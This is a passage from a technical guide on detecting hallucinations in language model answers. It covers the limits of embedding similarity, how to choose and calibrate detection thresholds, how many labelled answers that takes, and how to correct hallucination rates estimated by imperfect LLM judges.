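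Cosine similarity can also miss differences in numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, such as an investor holding a 20% stake or a 5% stake. Across 18 ways of writing the numbers, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller ones 51%. This test is harder than hallucination detection, because the embedding has to reflect that 20 is greater than 15 and not merely that two figures differ.

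*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared similarities between numbers directly and found that, in 19 of 24 models, similarity followed how the numbers are written more closely than how large they are. A one-digit error can therefore leave the vector almost unchanged even if it greatly changes the amount, as when a 20 mg dose becomes 80 mg.

Training can target this weakness. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a dataset built from 83,689 short texts. A language model rewrote each text in a different style with the same facts, at 1.5 to 5 times the length, and also made a near-copy with one altered fact. The researchers then fine-tuned a small embedding model to place the rewrite close to the original text and the near-copy farther away. A detector needs this ordering, which reverses the usual relation between shared words and similarity.

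### One cutoff, six embedding models

Even as a measure of similarity alone, a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. Embedding models crowd their vectors into a narrow part of the space, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity, and how high depends on the model's training. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six widely used models on the same 1,379 pairs from the STS Benchmark. People had rated the similarity of 24.5% of these pairs at 0.8 or above.

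| Embedding model | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those that people rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The models order the pairs about equally well, and e5-base has the highest correlation. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 under three of the models and only about 0.2 under e5-base and gte-base. If the pairs were answers and source passages, a detector with a threshold of 0.2 would flag 82.5% of them with all-mpnet and 15.5% with gte-base. An operator who changes embedding models therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the new model is better. *G-IdiomAlign*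 (2026) reports the same pattern for idioms in different languages. Two embedding models largely agreed on the order of 18,785 pairs, but the same cutoff kept very different numbers of them.

Tacheny corrects each model's cosines by fitting an increasing curve that converts them to human similarity ratings. After this correction, a cutoff of 0.8 selected pairs with a precision of 79% to 86% for all six models. But the corrected number estimates how similar people would find two texts, and people may rate two sentences as very similar even when one has the wrong date.

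The right cutoff also depends on the task. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, Sadat and colleagues chose 0.6 for matching sentences to a manual, and Abdaljalil and colleagues used 0.95 for matching reference answers. Neither cutoff would be sensible for the other task.

### Easy errors and hard ones

A single-author preprint of December 2025 tested the comparison between answer and source on four datasets. It set the thresholds by conformal prediction, which chooses them from labelled examples, using calibration sets of 600 answers and a target of about 95% recall. Language models wrote the hallucinations in three of the datasets. The hallucinations in the fourth, Natural Questions, were made by swapping in answers to other questions.

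| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | False alarm rate at about 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped answers | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral | 88% |
| WikiBio GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 50% |

To catch 95% of hallucinations, the threshold must be low enough that only 5% of them score below it. On the swapped answers it was 0.474, which left plenty of room for correct answers to score below it. On HaluEval it fell to 0.060, and every correct answer in the test was flagged as a hallucination. If the score had been only one minus cosine similarity, an answer would have needed a similarity above 0.94 to pass. The author calls this the "semantic illusion", meaning that the hardest hallucinations resemble the source as closely as faithful answers do. Stronger embedding models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, did not solve the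 problem.

As a judge on the HaluEval answers, GPT-4o-mini did much better than the embeddings. It received the source and the answer and replied with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination". It raised false alarms on 7% of the correct answers (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%), compared with 100% for the embeddings. Those figures exaggerate its lead, because it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. The preprint estimates that at the same recall, embeddings would raise false alarms on 78% of correct answers, which is still far worse than the judge. Flagging 67% of answers at random would also do better than the embeddings, with 67% recall and 67% false alarms.

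The preprint attributes such results to a reversal in the score's direction, but its own average scores don't support this. Even without a reversal, a detector can do worse than chance at high recall if the scores of hallucinated answers are more spread out than those of correct ones, because the threshold then has to drop far enough to catch the lowest-scoring hallucinations.

The evidence is also limited because the answers came from old language models and the RAGTruth figure rests on just 65 correct answers, which puts its plausible range at 77% to 95%. Some of the results come from an ensemble that gives equal weight to three scores, so they don't measure cosine similarity alone. The preprint also classes HaluEval's false answers as real hallucinations because ChatGPT wrote them, although HaluEval was built by prompting ChatGPT to produce false answers. RAGTruth and WikiBio are better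 evidence about errors that models make without being told to, and their false alarm rates were lower, though still too high for most uses.

### Adding the question to the comparison

Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, an earlier paper by the researcher behind the Sydney and Canberra argument, makes a more favourable case for embeddings. It proposes that a hallucinating model tends to stay close to the wording and topic of the question instead of moving towards the source. The index is a ratio of two angles:

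SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source)

where θ is the angle whose cosine is the similarity of the two texts. An answer at 60° from the question and 40° from the source has an SGI of 1.5. An answer at 30° from the question and 60° from the source has an SGI of 0.5. High values suggest that the answer has drawn on the source, so the detector flags values that are too low.

The method needs some distance between the question and the source. By the triangle inequality, the two angles in the ratio can differ by at most the angle between question and source. Dividing by θ(answer, source) gives

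|*R* − 1| ≤ SGI ≤ *R* + 1, where *R* = θ(question, source) / θ(answer, source)

If the question nearly repeats the source, *R* is usually small and the index stays near 1 for both good and bad answers. As this predicts, the AUROC was 0.72 for the third of cases with the smallest angle between question and source, and 0.83 for the third with the largest.

On 5,000 HaluEval answers, the average SGI was 1.19 for valid answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. Across five embedding models, this gap was 0.92 to 1.28 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions, and the AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.82. SGI detected hallucinations better in long answers (AUROC 0.89) than in short ones (0.77).

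The source contributed little to this success. When Marin examined the two angles separately, the distance to the question separated valid from hallucinated answers by 1.39 to 1.62 standard deviations, and the distance to the source by only 0.38 to 0.45. The distance to the question alone did better than the full index. The follow-up paper reports the same pattern on HaluEval, where the plain cosine between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.941 and SGI averaged 0.805. These results are consistent with the 100% false alarm rate in the December preprint, because that preprint compared answers with their sources.

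The two papers' results conflict. In the first paper, hallucinated answers lie closer to the question than valid ones. In the follow-up, the correct answer is closer in 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs, even though the papers share two embedding models. The follow-up also reports SGI for 10,000 answers instead of 5,000, yet its results for three models match the earlier ones to three decimal places. The earlier results for all-MiniLM also reappear under a different model's name. Until someone reruns the experiment, the large effects on HaluEval are weak evidence for SGI.

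Answer length could account for part of these results. A full sentence that repeats words from the question tends to be closer to it than a bare name is, regardless of which is correct. For his own dataset, Marín asked one non-expert to answer 212 questions from memory, on subjects including medicine, finance and programming, and paired each false answer with a verified one. He kept the two answers within 20% of each other in length to rule out this shortcut. The correct answer was closer to the question in only 69% to 78% of these pairs, depending on the embedding model.

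He takes the drop from HaluEval as a sign that detectors there pick up traces of the prompt that asked for a false answer. But he also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write false answers to the same 212 questions, and those were about as hard to detect as the human ones, at 73% to 76%, so prompting alone can't explain why HaluEval is easy. The distance between its wrong and right answers seems to matter more. With all-mpnet, the average similarity between wrong and right answers was 0.10 on HaluEval and 0.77 for the human errors.

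On TruthfulQA, where the false answers are popular misconceptions, SGI had an AUROC of 0.478 and the cosine between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.365, both below chance. The false answers in that dataset tend to be short and confident, while the true ones tend to be longer and hedged, which may make the true ones less similar to the question.

### What the comparison can still catch

Cosine similarity succeeds most clearly on the swapped answers in the December preprint. If a system returns the answer to another user's question, or retrieves the right page and then writes about something else, the answer's vector differs enough in direction from the source's for a threshold to catch the error. Such failures occur in products that pass text between several components.

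Cosine similarity can also catch errors that bring in vocabulary from a neighbouring subject. Marín gives the example of an answer that describes the repair of misfolded proteins when the question was about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works. For subjects where false answers tended to go wrong in this way, the correct answer was closer to the question in 88% of pairs. Where a false answer kept the expected form and changed only the details, as in an explanation of a database command, the figure was 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A changed dose in an otherwise faithful sentence is an error of this second kind, so a cosine threshold is not a reliable way to catch it.

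### Four choices to fix

The first choice is the embedding model, because it determines the scale of every score. The record should include the model's exact version and any text the software adds to the input, such as the "query:" prefix that Tacheny used with e5-base. A model that does well at search may still be a poor choice here, since search rewards finding the right topic. A better test is whether source sentences with a changed number or an added "not" score lower than accurate paraphrases.

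The next choice is how to split the source and the answer. The longer a passage is, the less each fact tends to affect its vector. If a passage's vector were the average of four perpendicular sentence vectors of equal length, a sentence copied word for word would have a similarity of only 0.5 to the whole passage. Using single sentences avoids this but produces the merging problem that Sadat and colleagues found, where a supported answer sentence draws on two source sentences. Overlapping passages of two or three sentences are a reasonable compromise to test.

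The similarities also have to be combined into one score. Across source passages, the maximum makes more sense than the average, because an answer doesn't need support from every passage. In the example at the start of the section, the two passages had similarities of 0.96 and 0.6. Their average is 0.78, so a cosine distance threshold of 0.2 would flag an answer that almost matches one of them. Across the sentences of the answer, using the lowest similarity catches a single invented sentence but causes more false alarms on longer answers. Neither the maximum nor the mean works well if the similarities carry too little information. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.411 for the maximum cosine similarity and 0.409 for the mean on 5,000 test answers.

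The threshold should be set last, on labelled answers from the system that will use it. These should include errors that stay on topic. A set made only of swapped answers would lead to a threshold like the preprint's 0.474, which nearly every subtle error would pass.

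## Choosing a threshold and the labelled data it takes

Setting a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each hallucination caught. Doing this well requires a calibration set of answers that people have already labelled as hallucinated or correct.

### Twenty answers and four rules

Suppose a calibration set has ten hallucinated and ten correct answers, with these scores:

| Label | Scores |
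|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.77, 0.71, 0.58, 0.46, 0.41, 0.28, 0.15 |
| Correct | 0.82, 0.64, 0.53, 0.37, 0.32, 0.24, 0.19, 0.11, 0.07, 0.03 |

Suppose also that a missed hallucination costs $5 and a false alarm costs $1 of a reviewer's time. Four common rules give four different thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
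| Default | 0.50 | 6 | 3 | 0.63 | $23 |
| Highest F1 | 0.41 | 8 | 3 | 0.76 | $13 |
| False alarm rate of at most 10% | 0.71 | 5 | 1 | 0.63 | $26 |
| Lowest cost | 0.15 | 10 | 7 | 0.74 | $7 |

The default threshold of 0.5 needs no labels, but 0.41 is a better choice here however misses and false alarms are weighted, because it catches two more hallucinations with the same number of false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the scores are spread around it. In *HalluScan*, most scores from a resampling detector were between 0.1 and 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged very little.

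Two detectors can also make very different errors at the same default. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing text. On 2,675 RAGTruth answers, one of these, Perplexity Decider, had almost the same balanced accuracy as the ordinary language model GPT-6 Sol, about 82.7%. But Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and had a false alarm rate of 3.2%, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and had a false alarm rate of 28.8%.

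The F1 rule requires no prices, but it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

It also depends on which class counts as positive. Bouchard and Chauhan label correct answers as 1, so their F1 measures how well a detector picks out correct answers. On the list above, their version of F1 peaks at 0.71 instead of 0.41.

A threshold chosen to maximize F1 on one set of answers will look better on that set than on new answers. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore divide their labelled answers into five parts, find the best threshold on four, measure F1 on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. For the similarity measures they tested, Valjakka and colleagues report results with the threshold that best fits all the labels and with thresholds tested on answers held out from the tuning. They treat the first as an optimistic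 upper limit and rely mainly on the second.

Capping the false alarm rate suits a team that can review only a limited number of answers. A threshold can easily meet the cap on a small labelled set, but one false alarm among ten correct answers is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%.

The lowest-cost rule uses the most information. If π is the base rate, the expected cost per answer is

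π × price of a miss × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × price of a false alarm × false alarm rate

Half the answers on the list are hallucinated. If only 5% of answers in real use are hallucinated, a threshold of 0.15 would cost $665 per 1,000 answers, all of it for false alarms. With the same detector and prices, the cheapest threshold would then be 0.88, at $175. An operator who builds a balanced calibration set should therefore take the recall and false alarm rate from that set, but the base rate from real traffic.

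### A limit on missed hallucinations

None of these rules promises anything about the next answer. Split conformal calibration does, using only the scores of hallucinated examples. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, the preprint in which a cosine-based detector flagged every correct HaluEval answer, set its thresholds this way. With *n* hallucinated examples and a target miss rate of α, the steps are:

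1. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, *s*₍₁₎ to *s*₍ₙ₎.
2. Multiply *n* + 1 by α and round down to get *k*.
3. Use *s*₍ₖ₎ as the threshold and flag every answer that scores at least that much.

The argument assumes that a new hallucination is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change how likely any set of scores is. The new one is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it takes one of the *k* lowest places, so

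probability of a miss = *k* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

A new hallucination that ties with the threshold gets flagged, so ties can only lower the miss rate.

For the ten hallucinated answers on the list and α = 0.2, 11 × 0.2 = 2.2, which rounds down to 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.28. A new hallucination then has a 2/11, or 18%, chance of going undetected.

At α = 0.05, *k* is at least 1 only if *n* + 1 is at least 20, so the method needs at least 19 hallucinated examples. With fewer, it must flag everything to keep its guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same condition in its formula, where the cutoff is infinite if the calibration set is too small.

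That formula rounds up because it counts from the other end of the ranking. Sinha's also rounds up but counts from the low end, so the miss probability can exceed α. With his 629 HaluEval examples, it selects the 32nd score instead of the 31st, and the miss probability becomes 5.08% instead of 4.92%. The difference is serious with only ten examples, where rounding 2.2 up to 3 gives a threshold of 0.41 and a miss probability of 27%, against a target of 20%.

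The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky draw can lead to poor coverage. With 19 examples, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores, and the chance that it misses more than 10% of future hallucinations is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

A stricter version requires the limit to hold for most calibration sets. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), a paper on finding objects in images, chooses thresholds that meet the limit with at least 90% probability over the draw of the calibration set. It calculates this probability with the beta distribution, which describes how far a threshold's true error rate can stray from its target. Applying the same 90% requirement to a 5% miss rate raises the minimum from 19 hallucinated examples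 to 45, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1.

The calibration set contains only hallucinations, which matters because a detector can meet an error target averaged over all answers while missing every hallucination. If 2.5% of answers are hallucinated, a detector that passes every answer is wrong only 2.5% of the time, which meets a 5% target. *ConformalHDC* (2026), a paper on decoding brain activity, distinguishes this kind of average guarantee from one that holds for each label.

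The argument doesn't limit false alarms, because the threshold can fall as low as needed to catch the required share of hallucinations, no matter how many correct answers are also flagged. Allowing Sinha's detector to miss 20% of the HaluEval hallucinations instead of 5% lowered its false alarm rate only from 100% to 90%.

Calibration also cannot fix a judge that only answers yes or no. Sinha's GPT-4o-mini judge had 67% recall because it gave a third of the hallucinations the lower of its two possible scores. Sinha attributes this recall to the lack of conformal calibration, but calibrating the judge for a 5% miss rate would put the threshold at that lower score, and the system would flag every answer.

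### A limit on false alarms

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, calibrate on correct answers instead. They ask how unusual a new answer's score would be if the answer were correct. With *m* correct calibration answers, the conformal p-value is

*q* = (1 + number of correct answers scoring at least as high) / (1 + *m*)

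If a new answer scores 0.80, one correct answer on the list scores higher, so *q* = 2/11, or 0.18. By the same ranking argument, the probability that a correct answer gets a *q* of α or less is at most α. Flagging when *q* ≤ 0.1 therefore keeps the average false alarm rate at or below 10%. On the list, this flags only scores above 0.82, which have a *q* of 1/11. The simple cap gave a threshold of 0.71 because it used the observed rate of one in ten as the true rate. A conformal cap of 5% needs at least 19 correct answers.

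The method becomes more useful with several scores for the same question. Flagging whenever any one of them looks unusual would give correct answers several chances to raise a false alarm. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli sort the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and flag if, for some position *j*, the *j*-th smallest is at most

α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)] × *j*/*K*

The sum in the denominator allows for correlated scores, as when all of them come from the same samples. The margin ε allows for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, a 10% cap and no margin, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.020, 0.023, 0.2 and 0.4 lead to a flag because the second is below its limit of 0.024, even though the first is above its limit of 0.012.

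One study tested four consistency scores on four open models, using 20 samples per question and 1,000 calibration questions. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the combined method caught 82% to 91% of the hallucinations on TriviaQA. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it caught 57% to 71%.

The experiments do not test the guarantee itself, because the researchers chose the formula's multiplier empirically to reach a false alarm rate of 10%. They say that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for the strong form of the guarantee, under which the cap holds for nearly every calibration set. This is because the smallest of the four limits depends on the most extreme 1.2% of correct scores, or about 12 of the 1,000. Pooling the two datasets to get 3,000 calibration questions raised recall modestly in most cases, but lowered it from 81.7% to 78.1% for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA.

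### How many answers people have to label

The conformal minimums are small, but measuring an error rate precisely takes far more labels. For a rate *p* measured on *n* answers, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A false alarm rate of 5% measured on 200 correct answers is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 1,800 correct answers. Recall is usually harder to estimate precisely because it is closer to 50%. A recall of 80% measured on 100 hallucinations is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

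People have to find those hallucinations first, and how many answers they must read depends on the base rate. In *HalluScan*, that rate ranged from 2.5% for commonsense questions to 93% for scientific ones.

| Base rate | Labels needed to find 100 hallucinated answers | Labels needed to find 200 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4,000 | about 205 |
| 20% | 500 | 250 |
| 93% | about 108 | about 2,860 |

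These are averages, and a particular sample may need more or fewer. If a product rarely hallucinates, measuring recall takes many labelled answers because hallucinations are scarce. At a hallucination rate of 93%, correct answers are scarce instead.

Labelling only the answers with high scores finds hallucinations faster, but it hides the ones the detector misses, so the measured recall is too high. It is fairer to label all the high-scoring answers and a random tenth of the rest, then count each answer from that tenth ten times. The estimate of misses will then rest on few examples, so its margin of error will be wide.

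### When the labels are wrong

The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88). If each marked about 45% of answers as hallucinated, they disagreed on roughly one answer in ten. Agreement can be higher on other material. In *HALP* (2026), three experts labelled 200 answers about images and reached 0.89 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

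Even a few wrong labels can distort a threshold. Suppose a detector really has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, but 5% of the answers labelled correct are hallucinated. The measured false alarm rate will be

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 90% = 6.4%

More than two thirds of those apparent false alarms are hallucinations that the detector caught and the annotators missed.

Many researchers have a model or a formula do the labelling. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' consensus in 97% of the *HALP* cases. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with human labels on 1,853 TruthfulQA answers and found 95.3% agreement, after dropping answers that the model first labelled as hallucinations and then reversed. GPT-5-mini missed fewer than 0.5% of the wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

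That imbalance does little harm when hallucinations are common. At a base rate of 2.5%, though, 1,000 answers contain 25 hallucinations and 975 correct answers, and a labeller with those error rates would also mark about 83 of the correct answers as hallucinated. More than three quarters of the answers it marked as hallucinated would be correct. This would badly affect conformal calibration, because its threshold depends on the lowest-scoring examples labelled as hallucinated, and the mislabelled correct answers are likely to be among them.

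Because of the same imbalance, people may not need to check every answer. If the model misses almost no errors, they can check only the answers it marks as hallucinated, about 108 per 1,000 in this example. But the miss rate on TruthfulQA may not hold for other material. If the detector is itself a judge, it may also miss the same errors as the labeller, and the measured recall will then be too high.

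Labelling answers by word overlap is cruder and needs its own threshold. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference, allowing gaps. According to Valjakka and colleagues, some studies count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is above 0.3, and others require 0.5. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli used 0.3 and counted a question as correct only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers passed. A correct answer in different words can fail this test, so a detector tuned on these labels may partly learn to flag unusual wording.

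### Turning scores into probabilities

A threshold divides answers into two groups, but some uses need a probability, such as showing users how reliable an answer is or ranking cases from several detectors in one review queue. Raw scores can be far from the actual probability of hallucination. In *HalluScan*, the eighth of answers with the lowest hallucination scores from the resampling detector had an average score of 0.07, but 36% of them contained hallucinations. The eighth with the highest scores averaged 0.43, and 73% of them contained hallucinations.

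Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the labelled scores:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bs*)))

The fitting procedure finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed labels most likely. For the 20 answers, it gives *a* ≈ −1.79 and *b* ≈ 3.83. A score of 0.95 becomes a probability of 0.86, 0.50 becomes 0.53, and 0.03 becomes 0.16.

When the score is already a probability *p*, the curve can use its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in place of *s*. Liu and colleagues fit a model of this form to measure overconfidence. A slope *b* below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme. For example, with *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 0, a stated 90% becomes 75%. They found the decision models were overconfident, though less so than the GPT-6 models.

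Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It goes through the answers in order of score and, wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower share of hallucinations than the group before it, merges the two. The result is a staircase:

| Scores on the list | Hallucinated | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.11 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.37 | 2 of 6 | 33% |
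| 0.41 to 0.64 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.71 to 0.82 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 0.88 to 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The top and bottom steps show that isotonic regression is risky on a small set, since three hallucinations in a row don't justify a probability of 100%. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it is steadier with few labels, but it will be wrong if the true relationship is not S-shaped. Isotonic regression can fit other shapes if each step has enough labels. It may also give the same probability to answers that had different scores, while Platt scaling with a positive *b* keeps their order exactly.

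With a reliable probability, the cheapest threshold follows from the prices alone. Flagging an answer is worthwhile when its probability of containing a hallucination is at least

price of a false alarm / (price of a false alarm + price of a miss)

which is 1/6 when a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $5. On the staircase, every answer from 0.15 upwards meets this condition, and 0.15 is also the threshold that the direct cost calculation chose. The Platt curve crosses 1/6 at a score of about 0.05, so it would also flag the correct answers at 0.07 and 0.11.

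These probabilities apply to a set in which half the answers are hallucinated. If 5% of answers are hallucinated in use, the odds of a hallucination at any given score are 19 times lower, and a fitted probability of 67% becomes about 10%. Unlike conformal calibration, neither method guarantees an error rate.

### Correcting a rate measured by an imperfect judge

Sometimes the aim is to estimate how often a product hallucinates, and no single answer needs a verdict. The share of answers that a judge flags is a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If *h* is the true hallucination rate, *r* the judge's recall and *a* its false alarm rate, the expected flag rate is

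*f* = *hr* + (1 − *h*)*a*

Solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*f* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from disease screening. Sinha's judge had 67% recall and a 7% false-alarm rate, so a flag rate of 20% implies a hallucination rate of (0.20 − 0.07) / (0.67 − 0.07), or about 21.7%. In 1,000 answers, the judge would flag about 145 of the 217 hallucinated ones and 55 of the 783 correct ones.

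The two kinds of error nearly cancel here only by coincidence. A flag rate of 10% would imply a true hallucination rate of only 5%. A product with a 20% flag rate would therefore hallucinate more than four times as often as one with a 10% flag rate.

The corrected rate inherits the uncertainty in *r* and *a*. Sinha's 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 3.4% to 13.7%, and moving *a* across that range moves the corrected rate from 26% down to 12%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that combines all the sources of uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance is approximately

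[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m_c* + *h*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m_h*] / (*r* − *a*)²

where *n* is the number of answers the judge graded, and *m_c* and *m_h* are the numbers of correct and hallucinated answers used to measure its errors. With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 21.7% has a margin of about 8.4 points. The full method of Lee and colleagues also adds a few artificial observations to steady small samples, and gives an interval from 12% to 30%. The uncorrected flag rate of 20% would have come with a misleading margin of only 2.5 points.

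Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin would still be 7.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy there is exactly zero, so the interval cannot extend below it. For the judge considered here, an interval 10 points wide takes about 430 labels, split equally between correct and hallucinated answers. Lee and colleagues' method for allocating labels starts with a small pilot and then favours the kind of answer that contributes more uncertainty. With about two correct answers labelled for every hallucinated one, the total drops to about 390.

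A judge does not always improve on human labels alone, so this is worth checking. If people labelled 200 randomly drawn answers and counted the hallucinations, a rate of 21.7% would have a margin of error of 5.7 points, which is narrower than the corrected judge achieves with 200 labels. Similarly, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined beat using the human labels directly on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. GPT-4.1-mini did beat the human labels alone on an easier benchmark.

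A different correction, PPI++, starts from the human count and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in all answers − flag rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose people find hallucinations in 22% of a random sample, and the judge flags 18% of that sample but 20% of all answers. The sample was probably a little too easy, so the estimate should be higher than 22%. Adding the 2-point gap multiplied by λ = 0.64, about the best value for this judge, raises it to 23.3%. With 200 random labels and a very large number of judged answers, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, compared with 5.7 from the labels alone. If the judge is poor, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the human figure.

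*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared such corrections in simulations with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. According to Fiedler's summary in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), PPI++ used the labels more efficiently than Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains valid when the calibration set has a different base rate from the answers under study, as long as the judge's recall and false alarm rate are unchanged. PPI++ is therefore usually the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the answers under study, and Rogan–Gladen when they are older labels with a different base rate.

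Fiedler shows that reusing old labels can give badly wrong results when the judge's error rates differ between models. The test compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points, and a Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared calibration set increased that false lead to 33 points. PPI++, calibrated separately on each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

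The difference *r* − *a*, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. It was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, a small error in the calibration becomes a large error in the corrected rate when J is low. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low.

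## Why a threshold fails on new domains and models

A threshold tuned on one set of answers can fail on another for three reasons. The base rate of hallucinations may change, which changes precision even if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. The scores may shift, which changes the recall and false alarm rate at that threshold. Or the score may reverse, so that correct answers tend to score higher than hallucinated ones. These problems often occur together, but each needs a different fix.

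### A different base rate

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% wherever it runs. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers at the base rate of each of the three question sets in *HalluScan*.

| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Hallucinated share of the answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 744 | 186 | 7 | 99% | 75% |
| 74% | 592 | 148 | 26 | 96% | 39% |
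| 2.5% | 20 | 5 | about 98 | 17% | 0.6% |

When 93% of answers are hallucinated, a flag is almost always right, but three quarters of the answers that pass are also hallucinated. When only 2.5% are hallucinated, an answer that passes is almost certainly fine, but only about one flag in six is right, so reviewers may stop taking flags seriously.

The operator can correct for a new base rate by putting it into the cost formula and choosing the threshold again only when the recall and false alarm rate at each threshold have stayed the same. A new subject usually brings different kinds of error as well as a different number of them, which can change those rates.

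### Shifted and reversed scores

If a software update halved every score on the 20-answer list in the previous section, a threshold of 0.41 would catch three hallucinations instead of eight, with one false alarm instead of three. Halving the threshold too would restore the original result. A new dataset can have a similar effect without any update. For example, the cosine threshold for 95% recall fell from 0.474 on swapped answers to 0.060 on HaluEval.

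A reversed score has an AUROC below 0.5, and moving the threshold doesn't fix it. Replacing each score *s* with 1 − *s* does, but the operator needs labelled answers to find out that the score is reversed.

### Six detectors on 600 answers

For *HalluScan*, four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, 50 from Natural Questions and 50 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The paper calls these domains scientific, open-domain and commonsense. Software labelled the 600 answers by comparing them with reference answers. Six detectors then scored them:

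- Self-evaluation: the model rates its confidence in each claim of its own answer from 1 to 10.
- Self-consistency: the detector splits five samples into claims and measures how far the claims overlap.
- Semantic entropy: the measure described earlier, with five samples.
- Judge: the claim-by-claim design described earlier.
- NLI: a classifier checks each claim against the context supplied with the question.
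- Retrieval: the detector finds outside passages for each claim and runs an NLI model on them.

| Detector | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Self-consistency | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| NLI | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy, reversed | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Judge, reversed | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval, reversed | 0.454 | 0.510 |

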